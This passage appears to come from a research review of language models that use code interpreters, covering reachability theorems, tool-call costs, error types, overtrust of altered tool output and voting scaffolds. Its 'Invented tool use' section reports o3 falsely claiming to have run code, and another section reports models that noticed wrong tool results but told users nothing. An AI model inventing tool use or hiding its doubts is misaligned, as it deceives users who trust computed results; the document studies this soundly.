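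### Can a tool make new solutions reachable?

So far, the interpreter has mainly made models more reliable at things they could already do. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool also lets a model reach solutions it could not reach with text alone. They support this with two theorems and an experiment.

The first theorem compares the sets of texts that a model produces with at least some minimum probability ε. It states that for some ε and some family of problems, the set for a text-only model is strictly smaller than the set for the same model with a tool. The proof imagines a function that assigns a random string of m bits to every input, and that only the tool can look up. A text-only model has to guess the string, so

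P(solution without tool) = P(solution with tool) × 2^(−m)

With 128 bits, the factor is about 3 × 10^(−39).

This argument works only if the model cannot calculate the function. Lin and Xu describe the function as an idealised version of hash functions such as SHA-256, but the rules of SHA-256 are public, and a model could in principle follow them in writing. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a transformer with enough written steps can solve any problem that a computer program can. The first theorem therefore fits a tool that supplies information the model doesn't have, such as a search engine, better than a Python interpreter.

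The second theorem takes the length of the text into account. A strategy is feasible within a budget of B tokens if the model has a non-zero chance of carrying it out in a text of at most B tokens, including the prompt and everything that passes to and from the tool. Lin and Xu argue that for any budget, some problems are large enough that a model with a tool can carry out a strategy within the budget that a text-only model cannot. (They state the theorem as if a single problem size worked for every budget, but in the proof they choose the size after the budget, and only that version holds.) For example, a program that loops through ten million numbers and checks each one takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out every check would take at least ten million.

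The theorem assumes that the program stays short as the problem grows, which is true of a loop but not of a table with a million entries that the model must copy into the program. It also does not count the interpreter's running time, so a loop that would take a thousand years is treated as feasible. Finally, it applies only to carrying out a particular algorithm, so it does not rule out a text-only model solving the same problem by a shortcut, such as a formula for the sum of a long series.

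Within those limits, the second theorem supports the claim for long, repetitive calculations. It does not cover accuracy, because any text with a non-zero probability counts, however small that probability is.

#### The experiment

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python through reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. This model and a text-only model then both made 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model did not, and the reverse was true of about nine (1.8%). Those nine matter for the theory because both theorems assume that a model with a tool can always answer as it would without one, whereas a trained model may lose solutions it used to find.

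The text-only model in this test was the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so the two models differed in training as well as tool access. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning without tools did not increase the number of problems a model could solve given many attempts. Training is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but a text-only model with the same training would have been a fairer comparison. A higher token limit might also have helped the text-only model more than the model with the tool, since the text-only model had to write out its calculations.

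The model with Python had its largest lead on problems that a standard algorithm can solve. It still led by about nine points on problems that depend more on mathematical insight. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the problems into these groups after reading an outline of each solution. Some of the nine-point lead could come from computation, because a numerical search may solve even a problem whose usual solution needs insight.

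Lin and Xu read through the model's solutions and describe three ways in which it used Python:

- **Turning a problem into a computation.** In a geometry problem, the model first derived an equation by hand. It then wrote a program that went through all pairs of two whole numbers and checked for each pair whether the equation had a solution.
- **Exploring and checking.** In another problem, the model found √3 as a likely answer from a simple case. It tested this numerically on other cases and then set out to prove it.
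- **Handing over a long calculation.** The model already knew each step and used Python to avoid slips in tedious vector algebra.

Only the third is what a calculator does. The first two change how the model approaches the problem, because a code interpreter makes it practical to check thousands of cases.

### Testing conjectures on a simulator

*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro to apply the second of these patterns to an open research problem about Turing machines, which read and write symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. The Busy Beaver problem is to find the longest run among all machines that have a given number of internal states and eventually stop. For five states, the answer is 47,176,870 steps. For six, researchers had narrowed the unresolved cases to 1,094 machines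 that might or might not stop.

Running such a machine for longer rarely settles the question, so the system looks for a rule that summarises many steps at once. A simulator first runs the machine for five million steps and records patterns that recur on the tape. The model then writes its guess at the rule as a Python function, and ordinary code checks it against every recorded case.

One machine, Antihydra, repeatedly produces a tape with a block of *a* ones, a single zero and a block of *b* ones. If *b* is even, then in the next such tape *a* increases by 2 and *b* becomes 3*b*/2 + 2. For example, *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 become *a* = 4 and *b* = 14, which takes the machine 111 steps. If *b* is odd, *a* decreases by 1 and *b* becomes 3(*b* + 1)/2.

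A first version of this rule can match every recorded case and still be incomplete. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 9, it would leave −1 ones in the first block. Even a run of billions of steps might not reach such a tape, so the model can set one up and run the simulator from there. The simulation shows that the machine stops, and the model adds the missing case to its function.

Dos Santos and colleagues describe the model's ability to test cases it chose itself as essential for refining the rules. When a rule passed every test, the system had to prove it in the proof checker Lean. For each of eleven machines with no published analysis, the system proved that the machine stops if and only if a simple arithmetic process reaches a certain kind of value. No one yet knows whether the process reaches such a value for any of the eleven. Several of these results came from a second stage that used a newer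 model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gemini could guess wrong without spoiling the result because an exact simulator supplied it with reliable data and an exact proof checker rejected any rule that did not hold in general.

### What tool calls cost

A tool call takes time even when the calculation is instant. The server normally stores intermediate results for all the text so far, so that the model does not have to process that text again for every new token. During a tool call, the server may delete these results to make room for other users, and the model then has to process the whole context again.

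Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, estimate the total cost of a solution by adding up, over all turns,

cost = context tokens + γ × context tokens × tokens written

where a turn is the text a model writes between two tool returns. The unit is the cost of reading in one token, and γ depends on the model and the hardware. It is about 0.002 for Qwen3-32B on an Nvidia H100 chip.

Suppose a model with this γ reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes a 100-token program, for which the measure is 1,200. If the tool returns 20 tokens, the measure for writing the next 100 tokens is 1,344. If the program instead prints 5,000 tokens of intermediate values, it is 7,320. In a test with DeepSeek-V3.2, this measure had a correlation of 0.93 with actual waiting times, compared with −0.38 for the number of tokens the model wrote.

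Whether a tool saves tokens depends on what it replaces. On mathematics problems, *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found that Python could shorten a model's output because a few lines of code replaced long written calculations, though accuracy improved only slightly. For models that work with images as well as text, *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found no reliable saving, and one model often wrote more with tools than without.

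The savings are clearer when code replaces other tool calls. *E-Bench* (2026) tested eleven recent models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on tasks from real products, with and without code execution. Models without code execution could still call specialised tools one at a time. On tasks where a model always chose to write code, a single program could replace a long series of calls, and scores often rose. On tasks where it never wrote code, cost and accuracy were nearly the same in both settings.

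Many interpreter calls contribute nothing to the answer. Su, Huang and colleagues found that models often worked out a result in writing and then called Python only to confirm it. By then the context was long, so every later turn took more compute. The older Qwen2.5 models tended to do worse on mathematics when they had Python, and sometimes failed to print the result, so the tool returned nothing. Wrong solutions also used more compute on average than correct ones, even among problems of similar difficulty. The extra calls may not have caused the errors, since a model that is stuck will probably try more things.

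Calling a tool earlier or more often does not necessarily help either. Lin and Xu trained a version of their model to call Python sooner. This version made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and averaged 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested whether models would skip needless tool calls if they were told to use tools only when necessary, or if they were asked to consider before acting whether a tool was necessary. Neither approach removed only the needless calls. When the models made fewer calls, they lost far more accuracy per call avoided on hard tasks than on easy ones.

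## Error studies of models that have a tool

A model with a code interpreter can still give a wrong answer, because it can fail at any step it carries out itself, from deciding to call the tool to reporting the result.

In *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini, now an old model, ready-made functions from SymPy, a Python library for algebra and calculus. The model picked a function and supplied the input rather than writing programs, with up to five retries when a call failed. On 100 of the hardest algebra and precalculus problems in a standard benchmark, it got 19 right without the functions and 32 with them. The researchers sorted the errors in the other 68 answers into ten types.

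| Point of failure | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | Tool not used | Simplifies an expression by hand and makes a slip |
| Deciding to call | No suitable tool | The set has no function for counting arrangements |
| Writing the call | Wrong tool | Uses a general equation solver for a constrained optimisation problem |
| Writing the call | Wrong input | Enters an angle in degrees where the function expects radians |
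| Running the call | Limits of the tool | Gets no exact real solution for 9x³ − 20x = 8√2 |
| Reading the return | Return ignored | Solves sin 6x + cos 4x = 0 again by hand, wrongly |
| Reading the return | Lost precision | Answers 5.999 instead of 6 |
| Reasoning around the call | Mistake in reasoning | Chooses 5π/4 as an angle between 3π/4 and π |
| Reasoning around the call | Needless complication | Uses calculus where a simplification would do |
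| Reporting the answer | Wrong format | Leaves out the box that the marking program looks for |

Two of these error types depend on the fixed set of functions. A model with a full Python interpreter could write a missing function itself or search for a solution numerically. (The cubic equation in the table does have an exact solution, x = −2√2/3.) The other eight types can occur with any interpreter.

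The example of lost precision may instead show an earlier error. The tool returned about 5.9996 − 0.0882i when the correct answer was 6. Python's rounding errors are usually many orders of magnitude smaller, so the model had probably used a rounded or wrong number before it misread the result.

### Skipping the tool

*ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use, counts a tool as skipped if the task needs one and the model produces no valid call that runs, even if the model tried to make a call but got the format wrong. *ToolMATH* (2026), a similar test for mathematics, lists calls written as plain text among its formatting errors.

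When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro code execution, it still made mistakes on long sums, some of them because it didn't call the tool. The model has to choose whether to call it without a check on whether its own answer would be right. If it skipped the tool on 5% of the sums and got half of those right, skipping alone would lower its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

### Programs that do not fit the problem

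A program that answers the wrong question can still run normally. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a problem asked under which conditions no triangle exists, and the model worked out when one does. An exact tool would not have corrected this mistake. Wrong units are just as hard to notice. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but a function that expects radians returns −0.988 for an input of 30 without warning.

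When a call produces an error message, the model can try again. In *PruneTIR* (2026), models that recovered from a failed call mostly did so within a few turns. Otherwise they tended to get stuck, and as failed calls accumulated, they stopped checking their work and answered prematurely. The paper also reports that solutions with more failed calls were less likely to end in a correct answer. The failed calls may not have caused the wrong answers, since hard problems make both more likely.

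#### Calculating or programming

In *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two patterns of code use. In the calculator pattern, the model reasons in writing and uses code only for individual calculations. In the algorithmic pattern, it turns the whole problem into a program. They argue that many failures come from choosing the wrong pattern, even when the reasoning is sound.

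One of their two examples is 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!), where 1000! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. A model that calculated the factorials in Python and then divided them got an overflow error. Cancelling 800! by hand first, and then multiplying the remaining numbers in Python, gave the right answer. The failed program used Python's ordinary division operator, /, which produces a decimal number that cannot be larger than about 10^308, and this quotient has 591 digits. To get the exact answer, the program only had to replace / with //, the operator for whole-number division.

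The other example asks for the first ten-digit prime in the decimals of π. A program that scanned the digits found 5926535897. In the failed version, the model tested each successive block of ten digits in a separate call and eventually ran out of context. The prime starts at the fourth decimal place, so moving one digit at a time would have found it on the fourth test, but moving ten at a time skips it. Both examples are therefore weak evidence that the choice of pattern was the problem.

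Xu, Jiang and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on solutions in both patterns. They then trained it further to prefer whichever pattern a larger model judged more suitable for each problem. The table gives percentages before and after this further training.

| Problem set | Answers that used code | Answers that used code and were correct | Share of answers with code that were correct |
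|---|---|---|---|
| R1Math | 66.0 → 72.2 | 55.5 → 70.3 | 84 → 97 |
| GSM8K | 72.0 → 80.1 | 70.4 → 77.4 | 98 → 97 |
| MATH500 | 64.0 → 70.5 | 58.2 → 63.2 | 91 → 90 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 6.6 → 26.7 | 25 → 53 |

If the model had learned to choose better patterns, a larger share of its answers with code should have been correct. That share rose on R1Math and AIME but fell slightly on GSM8K and MATH500, where the gain came from using code more often. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its gain is from two correct answers to eight. The rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME is in the share of answers that contain code, although the paper's introduction presents it as a gain in accuracy.

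### Correct returns that do not reach the answer

Sometimes the program is right, the interpreter returns the right result, and the model answers something else. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example in which a model had to find the smallest distance *a* between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and report *a*². Python returned 17, which is correct. The model had got 18 by its own reasoning and gave that as its answer. (18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, which are close to the nearest points but not the same.)

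To see how often a model's reasoning conflicts with the tool return, the researchers had a language model sort more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use Python in mathematics. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. For every combination of four models and four problem sets, ignoring a correct return accounted for at least 15% of the wrong answers. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they do not show how often the models ignore correct returns overall.

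A model can also accept a tool's output but copy it incorrectly. Bie and colleagues found miscopied sums among Gemini 2.5 Pro's remaining errors, and in the MD5 runs gpt-oss-120b often passed a wrong value from one exact tool to the next. Copying a number takes a series of steps, so the risk of error grows with the number's length.

### Invented tool use

A model may also claim to have used a tool when it has not. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code in conversations where it had no way to run any. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

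Transluce suggested that one reason o3 falsely claimed to have run code is that it could not see its own reasoning from earlier turns. If a user asked how it had got a number, it would produce a plausible account without any record of what it had done. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a plausible but wrong explanation of how it added 36 and 59. A false claim to have run code is more misleading, though, because readers have good reason to trust a computed number more than a guess.

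Newer tests have categories for this behaviour. *ToolMATH*'s label for reasoning errors covers making up a tool call or its result to avoid a real call. *ToolFailBench* has a category for models that make a real call and then invent data that it did not return. The o3 finding concerns an unreleased model version from early 2025, so it does not show how often current models do either.

When a model claims to have called a tool, a developer can check the log, because ordinary code, not the model, runs every real call, but a user who sees only the reply can't.

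### Right answers with gaps in the reasoning

Tool use can also weaken a solution whose final answer is correct. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) describe "tool-induced myopia", in which a model with Python relies on what it can compute and leaves out the argument that the problem requires.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that splits into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. For the numbers 6 to 11, for instance, 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model started with algebra, then wrote a program that tried every pairing up to some limit. It found the sets starting at 1, 2 and 6, and took the search as strong evidence that there were no others.

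The answer is correct, but the solution does not rule out a larger set beyond the limit. A short argument would have done so. If the smallest number is n, no pair has a product above (n + 4)(n + 5), and no two pairs have products that add up to less than n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). A solution therefore needs

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20

which is the same as (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n can be at most 6. With this step, checking six cases by program is a complete proof.

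#### The comparison

The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems that Python can help with but cannot fully solve. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,000 of these problems, with and without a code interpreter. GPT-5 then compared the two solutions to each problem and chose the one with less serious errors.

| Model | Correct without Python | Correct with Python | Comparisons won by the version without Python |
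|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

The study also used GPT-5 to look for particular kinds of error in solutions with a correct final answer. With Python, mistakes in algebra and arithmetic became rarer, but leaps of logic, unsupported assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all cases. Fewer solutions were free of errors.

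This shift is plausible, since Python does the calculations while the model still writes the argument, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The judge's average preference for solutions without Python was small, and it reversed for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from the tool. Claude Opus 4 used Python on 99.8% of the problems, so heavy use does not always make solutions worse in the judge's view.

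#### How far to trust the judge

Most of the evidence depends on GPT-5, which selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted missing steps and classified the errors. It was also one of the seven models tested. Two of the researchers checked its selection on a sample of 40 problems, and both agreed with it on 76.2% of those it had marked as suitable. The researchers told it to penalise unjustified leaps when comparing solutions, so it may have marked down almost any solution that cites a program's output. Such a penalty is reasonable when the task is to write a proof, but less so when someone only needs the number.

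As a check, the two researchers read the ten most suspicious correct solutions from each model and found tool-induced myopia in 54.3% of them. Several measures had already indicated a problem in these solutions, so the rate among ordinary solutions is probably much lower.

A separate model that scores individual steps also rated solutions lower on average with Python (71.1) than without it (76.7). But its scores are a doubtful measure of quality, because without Python it gave GPT-4.1 mini 93.0 and GPT-5 only 57.5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems.

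Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that the judge's preference for solutions without Python grew with the number of tool calls. They ruled out program complexity as the explanation. Problem difficulty could also explain the trend, because harder problems may lead to more calls and be harder to justify fully.

The researchers then tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. First, they instructed the model to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary ones with Python in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Second, they trained the model on pairs of solutions with the same result, one with a full argument and one that relied on the tool. The judge's preference rose to 58.2%, but accuracy was only slightly higher than the original, at 27.6%.

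### Wrong returns that models accept

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how carefully models check a tool's output before using it. They secretly altered the numbers that a code interpreter sent back. Each of the 300 problems required a single operation, with 50 problems each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The model was instructed to use the interpreter and had to give the result to three decimal places.

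The interpreter ran the model's program correctly. Ordinary code then multiplied or divided every number in the output by

r = 1 + p/100

where p lay between 1 and 100, with half of the values expected to fall below 10. In half of the problems, it also reversed the sign. If the correct result was 100 and p was 10, the model might therefore see 110, 90.91, −110 or −90.91. The alteration stayed the same throughout a problem, so running the program again gave the same wrong number.

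Without a tool, the 14 models got 85.3% of the problems right on average. When the tool's returns were altered, they gave a wrong number from the tool as their final answer in 35.5% of cases. Some of these cases involved problems that the model could not have solved alone, so it had little basis for rejecting the tool's answer. The researchers therefore looked separately at problems that the model had solved in at least two of three attempts without a tool. On those problems, the wrong return still replaced the correct answer in 33.5% of cases. The table gives this override rate for eight of the models, in percent.

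| Model | Accuracy without tool | Override rate | Sign kept | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 93.0 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1 | 17.0 | 31.2 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3 | 42.8 | 69.0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 93.1 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 23.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | 59.2 | 76.9 | 41.2 |
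| GPT-5.4 nano | 93.6 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 |
| All 14 models | 85.3 | 33.5 | 50.9 | 15.5 |

Being good at arithmetic did not stop a model from accepting wrong returns from the tool. Muse Glimmer-30B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano were almost equally accurate without a tool, but GPT-5.4 nano accepted wrong returns far more often than the other two. Reasoning helped to some extent. Qwen3-235B had an override rate of 34.0% without thinking, twice its rate with thinking.

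The models rejected wrong tool results more often when the errors were easy to recognise. They accepted 13.0% of altered sums and 15.8% of altered remainders, but 42.7% of altered products and 57.1% of altered logarithms. gpt-oss-120b accepted every altered logarithm, including those with the wrong sign.

The results for powers suggest that seven of the 14 models checked the sign of an answer but largely ignored its size. The bases were positive, so every correct answer was positive. These seven models adopted between 48% and 50% of the altered powers, about what one would expect if they rejected every negative number and accepted nearly every positive one.

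In another version, the researchers made the errors much larger by multiplying or dividing the numbers by a factor between about 2 and 101. The models still adopted the wrong result in 24.5% of cases.

#### Doubts that do not reach the user

Some models detected a problem with the number the interpreter returned but used it anyway. Nearly every model called the interpreter more often when its returns were wrong. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B used an altered return in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of those runs and the correct value in 73.0%, but none of the answers contained a warning to the user. The 87.9% figure may be too high because it also includes remarks about rounding and formatting. Across all 14 models, only about 1.6% of the answers that used an altered return contained a warning.

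The researchers also looked for signs of the error inside three open models. A simple probe of the hidden state after the first tool return could distinguish correct from altered returns almost perfectly. This would mean the models had the information and did not use it, unless the probe picked up something else, such as extra decimal places in the altered numbers. When the researchers shifted the models' internal activity along the direction that separated the two cases, the models generally adopted fewer wrong returns. However, their accuracy improved little, and the strongest shift made them less accurate when the returns were correct.

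#### How much comes from the set-up

The instruction to use the interpreter probably explains part of the result, because a model may have taken it as an instruction to report what the interpreter returned. In a comparison with six models, Yang and colleagues put the same wrong number into the prompt as information from the user, and the rate at which the models adopted it fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models could therefore reject such numbers, but the comparison does not isolate the cause of the drop, because it also removed the tool and the exchange of calls and returns.

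The problem was smaller in word problems but did not disappear. On 871 questions from GSM-Hard, seven models had override rates from 0.3% to 35.7%, with an average of 21.4%, although the researchers never reversed the sign there.

Instructions to be careful helped somewhat. The researchers tried three added prompt instructions on six models: one to compare the tool's results with the model's own knowledge and the limits set by the task, one to check doubtful results with further tool calls, and one to report any conflict.

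| Instruction | Altered returns adopted | Accuracy with correct returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare with own knowledge | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| Verify with further calls | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Report conflicts | 38.6% | 99.9% |

Which instruction worked best depended on the model. With GPT-5.4 nano, the instruction to verify lowered adoption by 29 percentage points and the instruction to compare lowered it by 7. With GPT-5.4 mini, the drops were 7 points for verifying and 25 for comparing.

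### Why a model needs its own estimate

Outside such experiments, trusting the interpreter is usually right. Suppose that a tool returns a wrong number with probability t, a model working alone is wrong with probability m, and their errors are independent. If they disagree and one of them is right, the probability that it is the tool is

m(1 − t) / [m(1 − t) + t(1 − m)]

GPT-5.4 nano was wrong on 6.4% of the problems without a tool. If the tool were wrong once in 100 calls, it would be right in 87% of the cases where it and the model disagreed. Always accepting the tool's result is therefore a good policy as long as the tool is wrong less often than the model. In the experiment, every successful call returned a wrong result, so accepting it always gave a wrong answer.

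In ordinary use, a working interpreter hardly ever returns a wrong result for the program it ran. Errors are much more likely to come from the program itself, which the model can inspect for faults. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the code was usually correct, so models generally could not find the error by inspecting it. The results are therefore a better measure of whether models check a number for plausibility than of how often people will receive wrong answers.

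To recognise that a program has returned a wrong answer, a model needs at least a rough estimate that does not come from that program. If Python returned 44,763 for 347 × 86, two quick checks would expose the error. Rounding both factors up gives 350 × 90 = 31,500, so the product must be smaller, and 7 × 6 = 42, so it must end in 2. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku estimate the same two properties of a sum, its rough size and its last digit.

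Rough checks miss some errors. A returned value of 30,742 is also wrong, but it passes because it is below 31,500 and ends in 2. About a quarter of the altered numbers in the experiment kept their sign and were within 10% of the correct result, so a rough estimate is of little use for catching them.

Rerunning a program does not help if the program itself is wrong, and it did not help in the experiment either. A test with a known answer, such as printing 2 + 2, would have revealed the altered outputs immediately, but it would not reveal a faulty formula. To catch that, the model needs a second method, such as an estimate or a program that solves the problem differently.

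### Adjusting trust in the tool

The models that Xu, Ji and colleagues studied often did the opposite and ignored correct code results. The difference may come partly from the instructions. Yang and colleagues told models to use the interpreter, but Xu, Ji and colleagues' prompt for one family of models describes code results as only auxiliary and allows the model to reject them. The tasks also differ, because a code result is often only one piece of evidence in a long competition problem but is the whole answer to a single multiplication.

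To help models decide when to believe a return, Xu, Ji and colleagues measure how confident the model was while it wrote the program:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in the program and pᵢ is the probability of the most probable token at position i. If C is at least 0.96, ordinary code adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that tells it to believe the result. If C is lower, the added sentence tells it to improve the code or reconsider its approach. The method needs no training. It rests on the observation that models tend to write code more confidently after sound reasoning, as judged by a separate scoring model.

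The researchers tested eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. Each model's average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, with the largest gain for ReTool-32B, from 61.7% to 69.2%. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well. Accuracy fell with a much lower threshold, at which the models accepted nearly every return, and with a much higher one, at which they accepted almost none. For the four models with seven billion parameters, accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points on a problem set called Minerva and by less than 8 on each of the others.

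The score also depends on the length of the program. The researchers chose this kind of average partly to avoid such a dependence, but a single low-probability token still lowers the score less in a longer program. If the token that decides between multiplying and dividing has a probability of 0.5 and all the others are certain, C is 0.93 for a program of ten tokens, which fails the threshold of 0.96, and 0.97 for one of twenty, which passes.

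A developer needs access to the model's token probabilities to calculate the score. The score depends only on the code, which the model writes before the interpreter returns anything. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model that confidently wrote a correct one-line program would therefore have passed the threshold and received the added instruction to accept the altered number.

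## Systems built to compute exactly without an outside calculator

Some researchers have built systems in which a neural network carries out long calculations without error and without a calculator or code interpreter. These systems prove that a network can compute exactly under the conditions their builders chose. An ordinary chatbot lacks the special weights or surrounding code these systems rely on, so their results don't show that it multiplies numbers the same way. The systems also differ in how much of the computation the surrounding code does.

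### A million moves by voting

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs needs 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, thousands of times more than the models in Apple's test could list correctly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a scaffold that solved the 20-disc puzzle without a wrong move using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode.

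MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disc. The model returns its move and the new position, and ordinary code puts both into the next prompt. The recursive method in Apple's test required a model to keep track of unfinished instructions, but here the only state it needs is the previous move and the current position.

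Separate calls still leave a million chances for error, but they let the code take a vote on every move. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is correct with probability p, the answers are independent, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the correct one wins with probability

P = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The table applies this formula to a model that gets 1% of moves wrong.

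| Required lead k | Error rate after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a 1% error rate, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead one or two votes larger. In the actual run, a lead of three votes was enough because gpt-4.1-mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand.

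Voting on longer stretches of moves would be far less efficient. With a 1% error rate per move, a call that had to produce 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the code would hardly ever have two correct lists to count as matching votes.

#### When errors are not independent

The calculation fails if the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose that for one move it gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer the other 40%. The correct answer then wins the vote 23% of the time if winning requires a lead of three votes, and only 2% of the time if it requires a lead of ten, so more voting makes the error more likely. One such error is enough to make the whole solution wrong.

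Move 10,241 in the MAKER run needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The top disc on the third peg was disc 2, but in some replies the model read the list of discs from the wrong end and took disc 14 to be on top. It then moved disc 13 there, which is illegal. The model made the same wrong move in each of these replies but wrote the new position in two different ways, so the code counted them as separate answers. If they had matched, their votes would have counted toward a single wrong answer.

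To reduce shared errors, the code discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues found that about 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Removing these rare replies hardly changed the average error rate, but also discarding badly formatted replies reduced the number of moves whose first two votes were both wrong, where voting could choose a wrong move.

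MAKER uses voting to choose both the move and the new position, whereas in the MD5 runs a single model kept track of the state without a vote.

The result concerns execution only, since the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. In a smaller experiment, they let gpt-4.1-mini decide how to split up multiplications. With enough votes, this system correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

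### Moves that voting cannot fix

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that voting on single moves fails in the checkers puzzle from Apple's study. Swapping n red and n blue checkers takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for 13 of each colour. The prompt included a rule for finding a correct next move from any position, so the model did not have to search for a solution.

When each call covered only one move, OpenAI's o4-mini made most of its errors in the checkers puzzle on a few moves. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got the hardest moves wrong more than half the time but made almost no errors on most others. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, its error rate was at most 8% on any move.

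o4-mini usually chose the right checker to move but then wrote the new board incorrectly, typically by leaving out one red checker from a long row of them. Models also struggle to count long strings of identical letters, as Dai and Fan found. In the Tower of Hanoi each disc has its own number, which probably makes the position easier to copy.

Once a board with a missing checker wins the vote, it becomes the starting point for the next call. That call contains no earlier board for comparison, so the model cannot restore what was lost. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". Their remedy, LEAD, gives the model slightly more context:

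1. The code asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the replies agree.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current board and from the board one move earlier.
3. The code discards any prediction from the earlier board that contradicts the move already made.
4. The remaining predictions count as votes on the disputed move, and the code collects more until one answer leads by three.

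The table gives the percentage of puzzles that o4-mini solved at a low reasoning setting.

| Method | 11 of each colour | 12 of each colour | 13 of each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| One call per move, with voting | 76 | 16 | 0 |
| LEAD | 100 | 56 | 76 |

LEAD helps because a move that is hard at the start of a reply can be easy later in the reply. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when its reply started with that move. That rose to 74% when the reply started one move earlier, and to 100% when it started two moves earlier.

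The method uses far more tokens than voting on single moves, about 7 million compared with 1.5 million for a 195-move puzzle. It can also fail at its first stage, because the replies may all give the same wrong board. With 17 checkers of each colour, this happened so often with GPT-5.2 that the researchers had to compare 70 replies per move instead of 17. GPT-5.2 then solved 80% of the puzzles. Different models had trouble with different moves, so combining models might work better than asking one model more often.

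### Three cells at a time

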